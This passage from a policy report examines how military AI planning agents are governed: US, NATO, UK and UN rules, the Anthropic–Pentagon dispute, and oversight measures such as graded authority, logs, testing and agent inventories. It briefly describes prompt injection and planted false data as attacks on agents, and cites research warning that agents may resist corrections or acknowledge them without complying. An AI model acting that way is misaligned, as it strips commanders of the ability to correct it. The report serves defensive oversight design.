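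The narrow reading is easier to apply, but it makes review depend on how a function is sold. A function that ranks targets would be reviewed if a company sold it inside a missile launcher, but might not be if the company sold it as office software. The broad reading is difficult in practice because a review before purchase can establish whether a bomb is inherently indiscriminate, but reveals much less about a language model. The model's data, instructions and connected tools change every week, so a planning agent cleared in March could behave quite differently in June.

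### What US policy asks of a tool that doesn't strike

The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. As the Brennan Center points out, it does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review whether such a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Broader human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may be enough to meet that standard.

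The standard has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. The article also finds it unclear where agents that propose courses of action to commanders belong in the directive's categories.

The directive arguably covers target-ranking tools. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets an operator has selected, and it allows such a weapon's software to find, track and prioritise potential targets. A ranking program built into a weapon system would therefore be covered. A separate planning agent on a headquarters network probably wouldn't be, and the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities altogether. An agent that plans across all five domains could therefore produce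 a single schedule in which the directive covers the drones but not the cyberattack that supports them.

Just Security also describes a case where the time between approval and attack matters. A commander approves a drone strike on a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. Whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks is uncertain, since the commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists. A campaign plan can have the same problem if agents keep adjusting it for days or weeks after the commander has approved it.

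The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate* still treated the update as pending in early September, when the deadline fell. No replacement appears to have been published since, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

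Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risks. In a June letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and from tools that recommend targets. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders would struggle to judge the answer.

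Other US policies also apply to planning agents, but they mostly call for speed. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network, which it describes as covering everything from campaign planning to the steps of a strike. The strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its users intend. The Department of War set the limit on Agent Network selecting or striking targets in its later announcement of the project, so the limit doesn't automatically apply to other planning tools.

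NSPM-11 applies to all AI that US national security agencies adopt, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when needed. For a planning agent, that seems to require some record of what it did. The memorandum ordered standard testing methods within 120 days but allows officials to classify them. It holds commanders accountable mainly for free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and does not mention proportionality or the choice between courses of action. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that set safeguards for national security AI.

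These requirements need people to enforce them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers the GAO's October findings, in which officials said that AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing.

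Congress has done more about autonomous weapons than about AI that advises planners. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, one provision requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A planning agent that the directive doesn't cover needs no waiver, so the Pentagon would not have to notify Congress about it under this provision. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 is broader. It orders a Pentagon team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, which could apply to planning agents.

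The next defense authorization act may go further. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force. Because the provision concerns the decision to use force, a court or commander could conclude that a person meets it by approving an agent's plan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill in early December, and text that a Senate committee approves can change before becoming law.

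### NATO and British policy

NATO's and Britain's policies cover AI in general, not only weapons, so they apply more readily to planning agents. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability is probably the hardest for a language-model agent to meet, since a planner should be able to follow a recommendation back to its sources. But the principles are political commitments, and each member decides how to carry them out.

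The British defence ministry's 2022 policy asks for human-centred AI, clear responsibility, understanding among users, reliability, and work to reduce bias and harm. A 2024 directive, *JSP 936*, sets out how the ministry's organisations must apply these principles to AI from design to retirement. The directive isn't limited to weapons, so a British headquarters would have to assess a planning agent that a US headquarters could keep outside Directive 3000.09.

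Britain also says that weapons must have "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard that is about as vague as the American one but differs in scope. Neither country has published a rule on how long an officer must spend on a machine-made plan, or what share of its assumptions someone must check.

### The UN talks and the military AI summits

In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate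 a legally binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

These accounts differ in tone but describe the same outcome. The UN had earlier called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the conference fell far short of that goal. During the meeting, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

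Planning tools are probably outside the talks. The experts' 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. An agent that gives an officer three courses of action doesn't engage a target, but it could become one of those components if engineers connect its output directly to armed drones. The next draft could also change the definition. Before the meeting, Travers (2026) asked a wider question in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, which was what the talks would mean for the challenges of "algorithmic warfare".

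In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, affirming that international law applies to AI in the military domain throughout its life cycle. The resolution covers more than weapons, so it includes decision support. Such resolutions don't create binding duties, and this one mostly restated existing law and asked countries for their views.

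Governments have also met at summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Seoul summit's *Blueprint for Action* includes decision-support systems among the uses of military AI. Support seems to have narrowed since then. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

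A US-led declaration from 2023 is more specific. It defines military AI to include decision-support systems and recommends steps such as legal reviews to ensure that countries use them lawfully. This scope is wider than the narrow reading of Article 36, and it shows that governments can ask for a review without first agreeing that software is a weapon. Like the summit documents, the declaration isn't binding.

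### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Few rules are written for planning tools, so a supplier's contract can look like another way to limit the tools. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a contract can do this.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and xAI made similar deals that month. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

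The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it may do, and that a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hadn't kept up with what AI can learn by combining commercial data. Under the Pentagon's position, public officials set the limits and can also change them. Anthropic's position can fill gaps in the law, but it lets a private company set policy for an elected government.

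According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government relied on two separate legal grounds.

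| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August | Federal court in San Francisco | One designation was illegal |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The other designation stands, by two votes to one |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge in the first case called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. But in the appeals court's ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different legal grounds.

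The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. No later ruling or settlement appears to have changed the legal position by early December 2026.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. The terms it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so later changes shouldn't weaken the limit. But the limit is only as strict as those policies, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

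### What a supplier's terms can secure

Neither company's limits on autonomous weapons would stop most planning work. The limits cover what happens without a person, so an agent could plan an entire air campaign, rank every target and time every strike without breaching them, provided that officers approved the result. The evidence on human checking suggests that the quality of that approval also matters, but neither company's limits address it.

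A supplier could write terms that address planning more directly. It might forbid anyone to connect an agent's output directly to a weapon, or require the customer to keep logs and retest the agent after each model update. Such terms can set out what both sides expect and give the supplier grounds to end the contract and engineers a specification. They can also require the supplier to warn a headquarters before changing a model, which would leave time for new tests.

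Suppliers' terms are hard to enforce. On a classified network, the supplier may never see the orders, the targets or the agent's answers. If a headquarters connects the agent to armed drones, the company might first learn about it from the press. Suing would be slow, and a contract between a company and the Pentagon gives no protection to civilians in another country, who are not parties to it.

A company could build its limits into the model so that it refuses forbidden tasks. The company wouldn't need to see how the customer uses the model, but refusals are imprecise, and an agent that refuses halfway through planning can leave its users with an incomplete plan. The government also objects to limits that a supplier controls. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that US forces depend on without the government's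 knowledge and approval. This would allow a safeguard that both sides have agreed to and tested, but not one that a company adds or tightens on its own.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum itself refers to a pattern of conduct and doesn't mention contractual limits on use. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, but a supplier that shares Crowell & Moring's interpretation still has a strong reason not to ask for limits.

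A supplier's bargaining power also depends on how easily the customer can leave. The Pacific headquarters, which lost Claude in the dispute, responded by making its tools work with any model, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several suppliers. Once a planning agent can run on four companies' models, planners can switch to another model if one company refuses, so the refusal does not limit what the plan may contain.

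## Oversight arrangements for planning agents

Treaties, policies and contracts put few limits on agents that only make recommendations, so headquarters will have to set most limits themselves. Each arrangement in the table addresses a particular failure. None appears to have been tested in a published trial with a military planning staff, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
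|---|---|---|---|
| Graded authority | An agent acts alone where a mistake is hard to undo | Waiting for approvals | Security guidance and expert proposals |
| Limits on data and tools | One faulty or hijacked agent can reach every system | Agents miss useful data | Long-standing practice in computer security |
| Records of sources and rejected options | Reviewers can't see what an agent left out | Time to read them | Small civilian experiments with mixed results |
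| A named person for each decision | Everyone assumes that someone else checked | Officers may become too cautious | Mostly reasoning |
| Independent tests, repeated after changes | A new model behaves differently | Slower updates, more test staff | Different models' behaviour in the same simulated crises |
| Protection against false inputs | Planted or outdated data shapes the plan | Time to confirm facts | Successful attacks on agents in tests |
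| Practice without the system | The staff can't plan when the network fails | Exercise time and a larger staff | Research on automation in other jobs |
| An inventory of agents | Nobody knows which plans used a faulty agent | Administrative work | Conflicting official counts |

### Authority that depends on the task

A single rule for all planning work would be too strict for training scenarios or too loose for orders. Scale AI proposes three kinds of authority in a policy paper on US military doctrine: advise, recommend and orchestrate. The choice would depend on the function, the level of command and the consequences. The company leaves the definitions to doctrine, but a plausible reading is that an advising agent supplies information, a recommending agent proposes or ranks options, and an orchestrating agent runs a whole process by directing other software. A headquarters could then grade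 four common tasks like this:

| Task | Agent's authority | Person's part | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a training scenario | Orchestrate | An instructor checks it before the exercise | Students lose time or learn the wrong lesson |
| Rank supply routes | Recommend | A logistics officer checks the data and picks a route | Trucks can turn back, but the fuel and hours are gone |
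| Propose a course of action | Recommend, with a list of rejected options | The planning group checks it and the commander chooses | Forces may be in the wrong place for days |
| Issue an order | Advise on wording and conflicts | An authorised officer signs and sends it | People may die before anyone can correct it |

Scale AI sells planning agents, and its proposal suits its products. The company lists planning and logistics among the functions that "can absorb more machine support sooner", and recommends more human judgment for functions that are lethal, politically sensitive or likely to escalate a conflict. These categories overlap, because a campaign plan largely determines where a force will use its weapons.

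Independent proposals are more cautious. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out almost all planning of real operations. One of the six, the National Security Agency, is part of the Pentagon, which announced Agent Network the following month.

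*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades each action by how easily someone can undo it. Its four classes are actions with no outside effect, those that software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those that are irreversible. The system's rules set the class at which a person must approve the action. This is clearer than referring generally to "consequence", but it needs adapting for planning. A draft plan has no outside effect, so an agent's mistake in leaving out the best port would fall into the safest class. It makes more sense to grade a plan by what people will do with it.

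*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that people can't approve every step of a long task, and that developers should use an agent's track record to decide when to relax approval requirements. This could work for ranking supply routes, which a headquarters may do many times a day, but it works poorly for campaign plans. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of an agent's plans contain a serious error, a staff would have to check 299 plans without finding a serious error, and few headquarters write that many campaign plans in a decade.

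Approval also loses its value if the people giving it stop paying attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent's work to an observer who can only watch and switch it off. One level below observer, the user approves consequential actions, and the paper leaves open how to prevent "meaningless approvals". The most practical answer may be to request approval less often, so that a commander reviews, for example, three important decisions rather than 40 requests.

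### Limits on data and tools

An agent with broad permissions can do extensive damage. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. The equivalent in a headquarters would be a scheduling agent that can write directly to the system that tasks aircraft.

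The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its current task needs, with credentials that expire afterwards. Agents that read data should be separate from agents that act, and none should be able to change its own permissions or edit its own logs. *R-BED* adds that when one agent passes work to another, the second may hold no authority that the first lacks, and that the chain of agents must have a maximum length.

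Oversight can be looser in current practice. Christopher Clark, who leads AI work for the US Marine Corps, said Marines now build their own tools, such as agents that read their email. "The agent has access to everything the Marine has access to," he said, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*.

Tight limits on an agent's data access can leave hidden gaps in a plan, so each draft could list the data the agent requested but didn't get. An officer with the right clearance can then fill each gap or decide that it doesn't matter.

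Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, extend this idea to suppliers. In their design, a company's model produces structured analysis and never an executable command. State-owned software assigns tasks to models, applies the limits, keeps the logs and controls final approval. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no prototype. But it addresses the weakness of contract terms, because the limits stay in place when the headquarters changes supplier.

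### Records and named decision-makers

A reviewer who sees three polished options can't tell what the agent discarded. A useful record would therefore include:

- the source and date of every fact that the plan depends on
- the assumptions, with the ones that would change the plan marked
- the rejected options and the reason for each rejection
- the model version, the instructions and the tools used
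- any change that a person made, and who made it

For example, a commander could question this entry in a few seconds: "Northern port rejected because of one unconfirmed report of mines from 14 months ago."

Official guidance supports keeping such records. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies for reasoning logs that people can audit. But an agent's explanation of its choice may not match what produced the choice, so verifiable facts, such as which files the agent opened, are more useful. The six cyber agencies warn that agents' logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and people in the civilian experiments described earlier found full logs overwhelming. A one-page list for the commander, linked to a full log for investigators, would probably serve both better than a single document.

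Each decision also needs a named person who is accountable for it. One officer can answer for the data, another for the plan and another for the order. Naming them achieves little unless they can refuse. *R-BED* doesn't accept a human reviewer as a safeguard if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action. A night-shift captain with five minutes to sign a 60-page plan can't do either in practice, even if regulations grant the authority to do so.

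Commanders also need protection when they overrule an agent. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard asks what happens if a commander ignores the software and then loses. Punishing that commander would teach others to follow the software blindly. An inquiry could avoid this by judging the decision on what the commander knew at the time, and by asking the same questions of commanders who accepted a bad recommendation.

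### Testing before use and after each change

A planning agent needs a new test after each change to its model, instructions or data, because it may then plan differently. Wei and Shu recommend locking the version in use and keeping the previous one ready in case the new one fails. Before a switch, testers could run both versions on the same planning problems, including some the supplier has never seen, and examine every difference in the results.

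Tests should also check how agents respond to corrections. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) warns that agents may misread an instruction or resist a correction, and that current governance frameworks can't detect this. Defense One quoted the paper in its April article on the company EdgeRunner AI but credited it to Cornell University, whereas Sahoo works at Cambridge. The paper's main evidence is a hypothetical mission, and Sahoo acknowledges that the proposed measures still need calibrating and would add to operators' workload.

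The warning is too broad. It is less convincing for simple rules than for instructions that leave room for interpretation, such as "keep the risk acceptable". If an officer tells an agent to keep convoys off the hospital road, a validator can check the next schedule against a map. For both kinds of instruction, testers should check whether the plan changed, since an agent can acknowledge a correction without following it.

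The people who check agents' plans need testing as well. *R-BED* gives credit for human oversight only if someone has measured it with planted errors and a realistic workload. Where the consequences are serious, the measurement must come from outside the organisation being tested. A staff college could run such a test cheaply. It could put one error in each of 20 plans, mix them with 20 sound plans, and count the errors that reviewers catch and the sound plans they reject. The result would fill the largest gap in the evidence on human checking.

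Independent testers are scarce. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing had recovered to 45 by that September, but the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had ended. The office oversees weapon systems, so it might not cover a planning agent that is separate from them.

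Monitoring after deployment is also uneven. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The GAO pointed out that ten projects are too few to represent the whole department.

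### False and manipulated inputs

An enemy can attack a plan through what the agent reads, by prompt injection or by planting a false report of mines. Outdated records, such as the maps that misclassified the Minab school, can do similar harm without an enemy's involvement.

A headquarters can reduce both risks by treating outside text only as evidence, never as an instruction, and by labelling each source with its date and reliability. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends confirming critical outputs against several sources and making agents stop and ask a person when uncertain. It also suggests having agents check one another, though this is a weaker safeguard given the evidence on shared errors.

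Confirming every fact would take too long, so a staff can identify the facts that would change the plan and confirm only those. In the island evacuation described earlier, miscounting the buses by one hardly matters, but a tide table that is wrong by an hour ruins the plan. Exercises should include attempts at deception, because a checking rule that works on data nobody has tampered with may fail against someone who knows the rule. Scale AI itself recommends exercises with jamming, false signals, corrupted data and cyberattacks.

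An enemy that learns what makes the agents stop could exploit these protections by triggering false alarms to slow the headquarters down. The staff therefore needs a way to carry on without the agents.

### Planning without the system

A headquarters can lose its agents if the network fails, a supplier withdraws a model, or a test reveals a serious fault. Wei and Shu note that a system that shuts down in such cases may be safer than one that keeps running, but that a force with no substitute is then left in trouble.

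In the staff college experiment, the conventional staff did 70 person-hours of work. If the agents had failed, the two students using them would have needed about 35 hours each to do that work themselves, and more if they had never practised it. A headquarters that has cut its staff to the number it needs when the software works can't simply return to the old method.

To prepare for losing its planning agents, a headquarters could keep a reserve of trained planners, borrow some from another headquarters, or practise a much simpler kind of plan. Exercises could switch the agents off halfway through without warning, leaving the latest plan available only on paper. Scale AI proposes treating commanders' performance under such conditions as a measure of combat readiness, which would give them a reason to practise. The extra people and exercise time would use up part of the savings that justified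 the agents.

### Keeping an inventory of agents

The defence intelligence official who told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge had good reason to worry, because even the number of agents is uncertain:

| When | Count | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 100,000 built in about two weeks | A Pentagon official |
| May 2026 | Over 60,000 deployed | The head of the Pentagon's AI office |
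| Undated | More than half a million deployed | A page sponsored by Google, which supplies the software |

The April figure comes from DefenseScoop (2026) and the largest from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. The counts may use different definitions, and many of the agents probably do routine office work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists 378 reported AI "use cases" across the department in February 2026. One use case can cover many agents, and officials thought the true total was higher. According to GAO, the Pentagon is exempt from the rule requiring other federal agencies to submit AI inventories.

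A count alone would be of little use. For each agent, an inventory would need:

- a unique identity, so that its actions don't appear under a person's name
- a named owner, and a replacement when the owner changes jobs
- its purpose and level of authority
- the data and tools it can reach
- its model version and the date of its last test
- the agents it calls or creates, and the plans that used its output
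- an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it

The links between agents and plans are probably the most valuable entry and the hardest to maintain. If someone discovers that a port agent has been reading tide tables in the wrong time zone, the headquarters has to find every plan that used that agent's answers. Mallory Sword Glenn of the identity software company Okta told the forum covered by GovCIO Media & Research that auditors need to see which agent acted at each step of a chain and which person was behind it.

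A register of agents will be incomplete if registration is voluntary. The six cyber agencies recommend blocking any unregistered agent and regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running. The Marine Corps hopes to start using a register by the end of 2026 and to reduce the number of agents in the process. To limit paperwork, software could automatically register agents that help with office work, while agents that feed operational plans would need a full entry and a person's approval.

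### Who approves what in the evacuation

The island evacuation shows how these arrangements work together. In the table, a halt stops the agents from sending new timings or tasks, but troops and crews continue with the last approved order unless an officer decides it has become unsafe.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Who approves | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening before: check the data | List tides, fuel, runway limits and permissions, with sources | A logistics officer and a legal adviser | The harbour master's tide times differ from the file |
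| Choose the plan | Draft options and list rejected ones | The joint commander, and the island's government for the cyber work | A step needs a permission that nobody has given |
| Issue the order | Format the approved plan | The chief of operations | A time, place or unit differs from the approved plan |
| 06:45: decision point | Raise the alarm and draft new plans | The joint commander | Nobody has confirmed that the troops have landed |
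| By 11:15: change the plan | Compare a half-full ship with the night tide | The joint commander | The government hasn't extended the cyber permission past 13:00 |
| By 12:00: a half-full ship sails | Report passengers and remaining fuel | The senior officer on the island | People left ashore have no confirmed way out |
| After 12:30: no satellite link | Nothing that changes the plan | The senior officer on the island | The last approved order no longer fits events |

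The 06:45 trigger stops the agents if no confirmation has arrived. The satellite link doesn't open until 09:30, so headquarters relies on the aircraft's crew to report by radio. If the radio fails, the agents still stop, and an officer finds out what happened. A trigger based on a report of a blocked runway would not stop them in that case.

At 11:15 the staff lacks the authority to carry out either replacement plan in full, because both need cyber work after 13:00 that only the island's government can permit. If the government refuses, neither plan can go ahead as written, however highly an agent ranks it, and the staff will need a third plan.

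The ship's departure is the hardest step to undo. Once the ship leaves half full, the other 300 passengers depend on a road convoy and three extra flights, so the officer on the island should confirm the buses and the fuel before releasing it. That officer also needs a paper copy of the plan and clear authority to change it, because the satellite link will probably close before the convoy arrives. In the night-tide plan, the link closes before boarding ends, so the commander has to delegate the final decision while the link is still open.

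### Whether the checks take too long

These oversight arrangements give up some of the speed that justified using the agents, because every approval takes time and a headquarters can easily require more approvals than it needs.

Many of the arrangements take little time during an operation, though. Testers do their work beforehand, and software can enforce permissions, compare an order with the approved plan and keep the register. The remaining work is mostly people checking data and plans. In the evacuation, 4.5 hours pass between the missed landing at 06:45 and the late boarding at 11:15. If five specialists check the new plans at the same time for 20 minutes, the planning group spends 30 minutes on how the parts fit together, and the commander takes 15 minutes to choose, the total is 65 minutes. The agents' speed leaves time for this, because a staff that spent three hours writing the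 plans by hand would have much less time to check them.

A mistake can also delay an operation longer than a check would. If an error makes the ship miss the morning tide, the next window opens 10 hours and 25 minutes later. Even a 65-minute check that held up the whole operation would save time on average if it prevented that delay more than about one time in ten. Here the check doesn't hold up the operation, because the staff can do it while the troops are securing the port.

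The objection is much stronger when only minutes are available. If an attacker reached the port's pumps at 11:30, with passengers on the gangway, nobody could convene five specialists in time. The commander could instead approve a few responses the evening before, such as disconnecting the pumps and boarding by hand, and let a system or a junior officer carry them out. People could then check the responses while they have time to do it properly. This works only for events someone foresaw, and responses that could kill people would still need a person's decision at the time.

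An adversary that skips such checks may sometimes act sooner, and no published evidence shows how often that would decide a battle. The planted-error tests would at least show which checks catch enough errors to justify the time they take. If a second signatory catches none of 20 planted errors, the headquarters can drop that signature and use the time to confirm the tide table.
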